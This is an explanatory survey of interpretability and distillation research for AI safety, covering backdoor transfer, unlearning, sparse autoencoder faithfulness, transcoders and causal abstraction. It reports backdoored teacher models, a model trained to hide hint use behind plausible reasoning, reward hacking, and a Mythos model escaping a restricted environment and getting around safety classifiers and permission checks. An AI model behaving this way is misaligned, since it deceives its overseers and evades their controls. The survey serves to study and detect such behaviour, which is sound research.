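A teacher may have a hidden behaviour that its student lacks. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave two teachers a backdoor that made them refuse almost every request containing certain common words. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3 per cent of such requests. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities for ordinary instructions refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent, although their training included no example of the backdoor. The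 difference probably arises because the probabilities carry more information than the text.

Finding no backdoor in a text-trained student is therefore poor evidence that its teacher has none. In the same study, knowledge of a subject passed through text more easily. The smallest student learned from number lists written by a teacher that had trained for ARC-Challenge, a science test. It scored 8.9 points higher on that test than a student of an ordinary teacher. On GPQA, a harder test, the advantage was only 1.5 points.

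Distillation can make unlearning more robust because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. A model that has unlearned something often retains traces of it in its weights, which is why quantization can bring the information back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) made models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, and then distilled them into students with random starting weights. The students copied their teachers' outputs, so they behaved as though they had unlearned the material, but they took substantially longer than their teachers to relearn it. Such a student is safer than tests of its teacher would suggest, and a researcher who used the student to estimate the teacher's resistance to relearning would overestimate it.

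Shang and colleagues obtained a similar result with Zephyr-7B, a student that already knew some hazardous biology. They trained it to match a teacher whose developers had removed that subject from its training data. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the student's score on a hazardous-biology test rose only from 31.3 to 32.0 per cent, compared with a rise from 28.1 to 36.3 per cent under a standard unlearning method. Fine-tuning on mathematics is a mild test, however, because someone who wanted the knowledge back would train on biology.

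The company can check its assumption by repeating the teacher's safety tests on the student, both before and after the kinds of fine-tuning its customers are likely to do. The researcher has fewer options, but if the teacher is available as a service, they can send it the prompts on which the student misbehaved and compare the replies. However, two models can give the same replies through different internal steps, and studying those steps or running relearning tests usually requires the weights.

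## Does a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction preserve the behaviour that matters for safety?

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to see which features are active while the model runs normally, without changing the model. They can also replace the original activations, h, with the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ, run the later layers on it, and compare the resulting answers with the model's own. This comparison shows how much of the model's behaviour the features capture.

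### Running the model on a reconstruction

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaces the activation h with its reconstruction at one chosen layer. The method encodes h, keeps the k largest feature values, sets the rest to zero, decodes the result and runs the remaining layers on it. For Llama-3-8B, it keeps 64 of 131,072 features for each token.

Suppose the activations at some layer are three numbers, h = (2.1, 1.1, 0.4), and the SAE has one feature for each. The encoder returns values of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the two largest values and drops the third, so the rebuilt activations are ĥ = (2.0, 1.2, 0). The squared error is 0.18, only about 3 per cent of the squared size of h, which is 5.78. But the third number is now zero, and if the later layers rely on it to recognise a harmful request, the stand-in may answer a request that the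 original would refuse.

The most common measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance. It compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activations, h̄:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where both sums run over all the tokens in a test set. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0.

The change in prediction loss instead measures the effect on the model's output. A language model's loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If substituting ĥ lowers p from 50 to 25 per cent, the loss rises by one bit.

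Explained variance and the effect on a model's predictions can disagree as measures of an SAE's reconstruction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs throughout Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 or 160 active features. Using 160 instead of 80 barely changed explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to its original ones. Explained variance counts errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, but an error in one direction may have little effect on later layers while an equally large error in another has a strong effect.

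### Averages that hide rare failures

Both measures are averages over ordinary text, but safety often depends on inputs that are rare in it. Suppose an SAE works well on 99.9 per cent of tokens and fails completely on the other 0.1 per cent, which all come from one unusual kind of harmful request. If every token's activations are equally far from the average, the tokens it fails on account for only 0.1 per cent of the total variance.

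| Tokens | Share of text | Variance missed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 5% | 0.02 bits |
| Unusual harmful requests | 0.1% | 100% | 8 bits |
| All | 100% | 5.1% | 0.028 bits |

The SAE explains 94.9 per cent of the variance, compared with 95 per cent if it had worked equally well everywhere, and the average loss barely rises. On the harmful requests, however, the loss rises by 8 bits, so the model running on the SAE's reconstruction gives the right token 1/256 of the probability that the original model gave it.

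There is evidence that SAEs neglect rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from known features, so the features each SAE found could be checked against the true ones. When all the features were equally common, three kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. When some features were more common than others, the best SAE recovered 43 per cent of them and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. SAEs are trained to reduce total error, and a feature that is rarely active contributes little to that total.

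### What the reconstruction misses

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of the reconstruction error is systematic, rather than random noise that a larger SAE would gradually remove. They studied the SAEs then available for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to predict each error from the original activations with a linear formula. The formula explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size and, depending on the SAE, 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the full error vector, which includes its direction.

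A predictable error suggests that the SAE fails in the same way each time. If it always dropped a third of the activation along some direction, a linear formula could predict that part of the error exactly. Like quantization error, this kind of error does not average out over repeated runs.

Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes. With the number of active features held fixed, larger SAEs had less error, and the reduction came from the linearly predictable part. The rest of the error stayed about the same in the middle layers, even in SAEs many times larger, and shrank a little in some other layers. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. A researcher who finds that an SAE reconstructs some kind of text badly therefore can't assume that a larger one will fix the problem.

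The persistent part seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could still learn. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the persistent part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the other, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Yet the persistent part still affects the model's output, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

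They also tried to shrink the persistent part. A slower but better way of choosing the active features lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the persistent part almost unchanged. SAEs trained on the components just before the layer predicted some of the persistent part but left most of the error unexplained.

### Reconstruction quality and the effects of features

People often use SAE features to predict a model's behaviour, for example by estimating the effect of removing a feature. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests whether SAEs with smaller reconstruction error give better predictions, using six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B.

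For each prompt, they took the most active features, removed various combinations of them and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They fitted a simple model that adds up the effects of individual features, then checked its predictions on combinations it had not seen. One measure was how often these predictions got the direction of a change wrong. They also measured how much the features interacted, meaning how much of the variation in behaviour the sum could not explain. The table gives correlations across 1,800 prompts for each behaviour.

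| Behaviour | Reconstruction error and wrong directions | Interaction and wrong directions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Working out which person receives an object | −0.01 | 0.40 |

The values in the first column are close to zero, so better reconstruction did not clearly give better predictions. This is less surprising than it looks, because Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error in the activations while they removed features, so a large error could not disturb the behaviour directly. The result also comes from one layer of a small model. Even so, an SAE's explained variance is a poor guide to whether its features will predict the effect of an intervention.

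Adding up the effects of individual features often predicts their combined effect well. For features already active in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, this method ranked combinations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.59 when Ma and colleagues added 16 published feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B to steer its answers to exam questions, and it rose to 0.78 when the prediction also included the effects of pairs. A developer who has tested two safety interventions separately therefore also needs to test them together.

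### Better predictions from a less faithful copy

Substituting an SAE's reconstruction for the original activations can even improve a model's text predictions. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that, for each token, reconstructs the activations at whichever layer matters most to the prediction. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, substituting this reconstruction lowered the average loss by 0.20, while an ordinary single-layer SAE with the same number of active features raised it by 0.10. The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, but the result was almost the same when it used the model's top prediction instead.

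With this SAE's reconstruction, the model had a lower loss than the original model. But its output probabilities were much further from the original's than the ordinary SAE's were, with a KL divergence about 4.5 times as large. Zeng and colleagues traced the lower loss to what the SAE discards, which mostly has little bearing on the correct next token. When they put the discarded material back, the loss rose by 0.33. When they instead trained the decoder to match the original model's probabilities, the divergence fell by 80 per cent and the improvement in loss disappeared.

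The lower loss means the stand-in predicts text better than the original model, but it also means the two behave differently. If the stand-in corrects the original model's mistakes, it could hide the ones a safety test is meant to find.

### A certificate for the original model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask whether an SAE's reconstruction is close enough to the original for its performance to guarantee something about the original's. They call this predictive faithfulness, meaning that the stand-in gives nearly the same outputs, and they measure it by average prediction loss. Their bound, published in June 2026, is

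R(M) ≤ R(P) + g + Δ·η.

R(M) is the original model's risk, its average loss per token on the kind of text being tested. R(P) is the same quantity for the proxy, the model running on reconstructed activations. The reconstruction loss gap, g, is the average absolute difference between the loss with the original activations and with the reconstructed activations.

The last term accounts for missing features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of calibration text and pool every feature that is ever among the 64 largest. The proxy may use only features from this pool. η is the chance that a new input needs a feature outside it, and Δ is the most that the loss can then change.

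The range of the loss, Δ, has to be finite, but the loss −log₂ p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The model's probabilities are therefore averaged equally with those of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this keeps the loss between about 1 and 18 bits, so Δ is 16.97 bits.

With the SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the proxy's loss was 6.206 bits, the gap was 0.915, and 0.29 per cent of new inputs needed a missing feature. The bound is then

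6.206 + 0.915 + 16.97 × 0.0029 ≈ 7.17 bits.

These are estimates from a sample, so the certificate adds an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is 0.75 bits and the final figure is 7.92 bits. A uniform guess would score 16.97 bits.

There has to be enough calibration text. With an eighth as much, the pool missed a feature on 24.7 per cent of new inputs and the certified figure rose to 12.05 bits, although the reconstruction was no worse.

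### Which layers and models give a useful bound

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Proxy's loss (bits) | Gap (bits) | Bound with unlimited samples (bits) | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
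| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layers 4 to 16, the bound is worse than a uniform guess, and no amount of data can change that. From layer 20 onwards, it is better than a uniform guess. Later layers do better partly because their SAEs reconstruct the activations more accurately and partly because the rest of the model amplifies the remaining error less.

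This pattern is not general. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the certified figure hardly depended on the layer. The main results for the three models, with 10,000 samples each, were:

| Model and layer | Original's measured loss | Proxy's loss | Certified limit | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 17.97 |
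| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 16.97 |

All three also passed a stricter version of the test, in which the proxy's part of the bound has to hold for every possible pool of the same size.

The bound can beat a uniform guess even when the SAE greatly distorts the model's predictions. It counts the SAE's damage twice, once in the proxy's higher loss and again in the gap. For Llama-3-8B, whose own loss is about 5.3 bits, the bound would still beat a uniform guess with a gap of up to about 5.8 bits, if no features were missing. With a gap that large, the proxy could give the right token less than a fiftieth of the probability the original does, on a geometric average. Testing the original directly on 10,000 samples limits its loss to 5.50 bits, which is tighter than the certificate's limit, but, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out, this provides no information about the SAE.

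The last column of the layer table is more relevant to safety. Even at layer 30, the reconstruction changed the model's top choice of token one time in three. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 4-bit copies changed fewer than 6 per cent of decisions, but those were choices from a fixed list, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The SAE might do better with other settings. Its developers trained it to use 192 active features, not 64, and the bound generally became easier to achieve when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept more features.

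Scores on common-sense tests fell too. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 63.4 to 58.2 per cent with the SAE at layer 30, and to 27.3 per cent with it at layer 4, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four endings. None of the three tests involves harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the model would still refuse one.

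### Rare behaviour and the meaning of features

The certificate covers average loss on English web pages, cut into sequences of 32 tokens. Suppose one sequence in 10,000 calls for a refusal, and the proxy gets every one of these as wrong as possible. The average loss then changes by at most 16.97 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0017 bits. The allowance for sampling error alone is more than 400 times as large, so a certificate of this kind cannot show that the proxy and the original behave alike on rare harmful requests.

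One of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiments shows how little the average loss depends on rare features. They removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 14 per cent of the SAE's features. The proxy's loss stayed at 6.21 bits, although 89 per cent of new inputs had one of the removed features among their 64 largest. The bound rose to 22.1 bits because its last term uses the worst case whenever a feature is missing. But that term is the same for every missing feature, whether it represents a rare surname or an attempt to deceive.

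The certificate also depends on the kind of text. It was still better than a guess when random tokens replaced 15 per cent of the words, but not when all the text was random tokens. A certificate for ordinary web pages does not cover an attacker's prompts, which may look nothing like those pages.

A good bound also doesn't show what the features mean. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which an SAE is a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose one feature is active only for harmful requests and another only for medical questions. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new features that rebuild exactly the same activations, so every measure of reconstruction is unchanged. But each new feature responds to both kinds of text, so neither distinguishes harmful requests from medical questions.

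Limiting the number of active features does not always single out one SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that always lie along a single direction and proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct them with no error. One such SAE uses two features, 60 degrees to either side of the true direction, whose contributions add up to the original activation. Removing one of them leaves an error as large as the activation itself. An experiment that removes "the feature" for some concept can therefore give different results with two SAEs that both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

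Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal show that the features matter to the reconstruction. When they kept the same feature values but assigned them to the wrong features, the gap grew substantially in all three models. They note that this would also happen with features that mean nothing to a person. The test doesn't establish whether a stand-in with the right outputs also works the same way as the original.

Features can still be useful for controlling a model. In work by He and colleagues, strengthening selected features pushed Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. But Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a behaviour can persist after its features are suppressed, because the reconstruction error can carry enough information to sustain it.

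### SAE features in a developer's safety assessment

Anthropic publishes each major model with a system card, which reports safety and capability tests. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the interpretability methods Anthropic had tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

Two months later, Anthropic used them again in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the network. It used a snapshot of the model from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the same summary reports that Anthropic used features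 to monitor training transcripts for signs of deception and of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

Anthropic also used its interpretability tools to examine incidents in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview had taken reckless or deceptive actions while pursuing users' goals. In one case, the model escaped a restricted environment and posted about the exploit on public websites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the tools revealed features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

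Reading features in this way does not require feeding the reconstruction back into the model, so the reconstruction error can't change the behaviour under study. It can still cause investigators to miss a problem. An active "avoiding suspicion" feature gives them a reason to look more closely at a transcript, but its inactivity is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the relevant information may lie in the error, or the SAE may never have learned a feature for it. If the model's weights changed after the snapshot, the findings also may not hold for the later model.

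A feature can also be active without influencing what the model does, so Anthropic used checks on the model's own computation. One was gradient attribution, which identifies the features that matter to a particular action by estimating how much the output would change if each were slightly stronger or weaker. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes another, in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model had detected a test but not mentioned it in its output, then suppressed those representations to see whether its behaviour changed. A change in behaviour is good evidence that the representations matter. If nothing changes, the model may still contain the information that it is being tested in some other form.

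Most of the evidence in these assessments comes from running the model without such changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that its tests used the final snapshots of the models unless otherwise specified. The alignment chapter draws on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, monitoring of its use inside the company and a report from an outside tester. Analyses of the model's internals take up about four of the chapter's nearly fifty pages and appear under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", so they supplement the behavioural tests rather than replace them. The monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions monitored, which is so rare that a measure of average prediction loss would almost certainly have missed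 it.

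## If a stand-in gives the same outputs, does it work in the same way?

Suppose one model refuses harmful requests because it recognises the harm, and another refuses them only when it recognises a test. Both refuse in the laboratory, but only the first refuses when the public makes the same requests. A claim that a model does not reason towards a hidden goal is therefore about its mechanism, which determines how it responds to inputs nobody has tried.

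In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints planted in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without. Someone who read only its reasoning would conclude that it had worked out the answers.

A stand-in can support claims of this kind only if it produces its outputs by the same internal steps as the original, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. The certificate for sparse autoencoders measured only predictive faithfulness, which is how closely the stand-in's outputs match the original's.

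### Replacement models

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations called the residual stream. An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. A replacement model is the original model with some components swapped for approximations that are easier to interpret, such as transcoders.

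Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the feed-forward layers of two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ),

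where a(k) lists the feature values at layer k and W(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which those features write to layer ℓ. The training objective is like an SAE's, with the squared error summed over all the layers.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. With this transcoder in place, the model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts and the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a replacement model of a network with 0.6 billion weights, on prompts written for that study.

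To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at each layer, and add that error back as a constant. If a layer's true output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.6, the constant is 0.4. They also freeze the attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others, and the scaling factors that normalise the activations. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

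The constants guarantee this exact match however badly the transcoder works, so the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. The constants also stay fixed when a researcher changes a feature, although the true error might change. The local model's attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, is a hypothesis about how the original model works.

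### Checking the hypothesis on the original

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows a "Texas" feature leading to "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such an explanation is primarily an explanation of the substitute. But it grants that this check is partly independent of the substitute, because the answer comes from the original model, and a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

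Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of check more broadly. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph from the original model and measured how much later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the changes could end up very different.

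Ameisen and colleagues note that some of the agreement is almost guaranteed, because with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature nearly has to match the graph. The informative part of the test is whether the knock-on effects appear. To change the answer, they also often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value instead of just switching it off. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

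Three gaps in the graphs matter most for safety. First, the graphs take attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended to some tokens and not others. When Haiku picked the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph showed it copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option. Second, the graphs show only active features, so they omit suppressed features, whose absence may explain what the model did. Third, reconstruction error can hide the source of a behavior. When the model refused a disguised request to write malware, almost everything the graph showed at the disguised words was reconstruction error, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

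As with SAE features, a graph can therefore reveal a hidden goal more easily than it can rule one out. If it shows no feature for deceiving the user, deceptive reasoning could still be in the errors, the attention patterns or an inactive feature.

### A transcoder that memorises

Even a transcoder with almost no error may compute its output differently from the layer it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons for each number, because

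|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then makes one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, for example as 5 per cent of the training data. The original network treats p like any other input and uses three active neurons, one for each 1. But the transcoder's training penalises active features, and it can save two of them by learning a single feature that recognises p and writes out the whole answer:

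p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b).

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are constants. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature on its own gives these outputs for the first three numbers:

| Input | Original network | Memorised feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder's other features would make up some of the difference on the last two inputs. On p itself, the transcoder gives exactly the right outputs but computes them in the wrong way. In the original, each output depends only on its own input, whereas in the transcoder all three outputs depend on all three inputs. The memorised feature appeared when the combination of repetition and pressure to keep few features active was strong enough.

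The difference is visible in a layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, the original's Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere. So Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. Calculating the full Jacobians would take a lot of compute, so training compares their effects on random directions. The memorised feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

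Olah describes the note as very preliminary and points out a limit on how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the original model's. The transcoder has to predict the true activations after every layer, with only one non-linear step per layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory must match after every step would probably have to be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because it can predict a late layer's output from features it computed much earlier.

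### Several steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows what can happen with that freedom. Its toy network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

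One of the first two equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The other two do the same for c and d. The second layer adds all four, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it gives 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder's structure implies that the second layer does not use the first layer's results, but when those results are blocked, the real network can no longer compute the answer.

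The training penalty encourages this shortcut. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, which depends on the combined length of all the directions the feature writes in. Writing equally to four layers only doubles that length (√4), while using four separate features would quadruple the penalty.

Such shortcuts may be rare in large models. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs. With 30 pairs instead of two, the first layer would need 60 neurons, but a lookup table would need more than a billion features to cover every combination whose answer is yes. A transcoder trained on a computation like that would have to keep the intermediate step.

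The paper's evidence from real models is preliminary, and there is no known right answer to check it against. Gemma 2 2B can recite a common software licence, including the word "sell" in a list of verbs. A cross-layer transcoder showed the model recalling the word from memory. Separate transcoders for each layer showed general features for present-tense verbs working together with memory of the licence. Suppressing those verb features in the model changed "sell" to "selling", which favours the account from the separate transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had also seen a cross-layer transcoder condense a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features into the first layer. They valued the simpler graph, but acknowledged that it would be unfaithful if the original model built up the idea in stages.

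The proposed fixes are to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or to let it write only to the next few layers. So far, little evidence supports either one.

### Which features match the original's computation

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the Jacobian comparison to real models, examining 13 public single-layer transcoders. They found that many features were near-copies of individual neurons in the original. In the later layers of most models, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity.

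In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original's. The features that copy neurons scored as well on their own as the full transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Those other features also depended on the random starting point of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different starting points, only 22,000 features appeared in both. It is hard to argue that the original model uses a feature that disappears when the transcoder is retrained.

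A low score is not enough to tell whether the stand-in works in the same way. Olah expects even a good transcoder to miss part of the Jacobian, because neurons that represent several concepts at once blur it. The measure also covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test faithfulness under larger interventions. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least, which Shabalin and Piotrowski take as tentative evidence that the links across layers are not faithful.

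The model's original neurons may make a better stand-in than a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a small linear correction. The resulting model's output probabilities were closer to the original's than a transcoder's were, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but they didn't use such a correction. Neurons did miss some specific concepts that transcoders captured easily, such as particular two-word phrases.

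### Intervening and simplifying

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, gives an exact meaning to "works in the same way". It compares a network with a simpler algorithm that people can understand. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the condition as an equation, which in plainer notation is

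simplify(run(network with change I)) = run(algorithm with matching change I′).

Take an algorithm with three variables: S, c and Y. It receives a, b and c, computes S = a + b, and then outputs Y = S + c. Two networks, each with two neurons, give the same output for every input:

- Network A computes n₁ = 2a and n₂ = 2b, then outputs (n₁ + n₂)/2 + c.
- Network B computes n₁ = a and n₂ = b + c, then outputs n₁ + n₂.

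Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third to get Y. We run the algorithm and a network that gives the same outputs on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and on (4, 6, 5), where S is 10. If we put the second run's S into the algorithm's first run, Y becomes 10 + 3 = 13. A network that works in the same way must have some part whose value, when copied from the second run into the first, makes the network output 13.

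| Transplanted neurons | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| n₁ | 9 | 9 |
| n₂ | 10 | 12 |
| Both | **13** | 15 |

In network A, the two neurons together correspond to S, and the simplifying map is S = (n₁ + n₂)/2. No transplant works in network B because it adds b to c before using a, so it never computes a + b.

Researchers repeat such transplants over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Because a real model seldom stores a variable like S in a few identifiable neurons, they train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that one part of the result corresponds to S. They transplant that part and convert the result back into activations.

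### When the test becomes empty

The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every network passes the test for every algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, most importantly, that no two inputs produce identical activations and that some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.

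This argument resembles the lookup table example above. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. An unlimited map can then compute what the algorithm would output after the transplant, and choose activations that make the network output the same answer. The map is then doing the computation, and the network only reads out the result. This doesn't work for Network B because it merges b and c, so different inputs can produce the same activations.

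Experiments showed the same thing. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm under test selects a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complex map, language models with random, untrained weights matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of transplants, although they could not do the task at all.

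Limiting the map makes the test somewhat informative again. With linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, agreement in the same experiment rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only after full training. Researchers can also test the map on unfamiliar material. The complex map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Another check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network, where a high score must come from the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses more philosophical restrictions, such as allowing only "natural" internal states or requiring independent evidence of what a state represents.

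The restriction to linear maps needs its own justification, since some models seem to store information in non-linear ways. It also isn't strict enough, because *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output, into one false feature.

Suppose a model records the gender of a sentence's subject as g, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and chooses a plural verb when another activation, n, is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. A linear map can rewrite g and n as u = (g + n)/2 and v = (g − n)/2. For "man", u is −0.75 and v is −0.25. For "woman", u is 0.25. If we copy that u into the "man" sentence and convert back, n = u − v becomes 0.5, and the model chooses "are" instead of "is". The model doesn't use gender to choose the verb, but this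 swap makes it appear to.

Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in a real model, Pythia 1B. They also found a more plausible one in Llama 3.1 8B, for the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Transplanting it changed the tens digit as predicted, but deleting the two directions involved lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of features matching the neurons Llama uses for addition, accuracy fell from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. A transplant shows that a direction can control an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. Deletion helps to test that, though it is not conclusive because language models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

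### Scores that depend on the method

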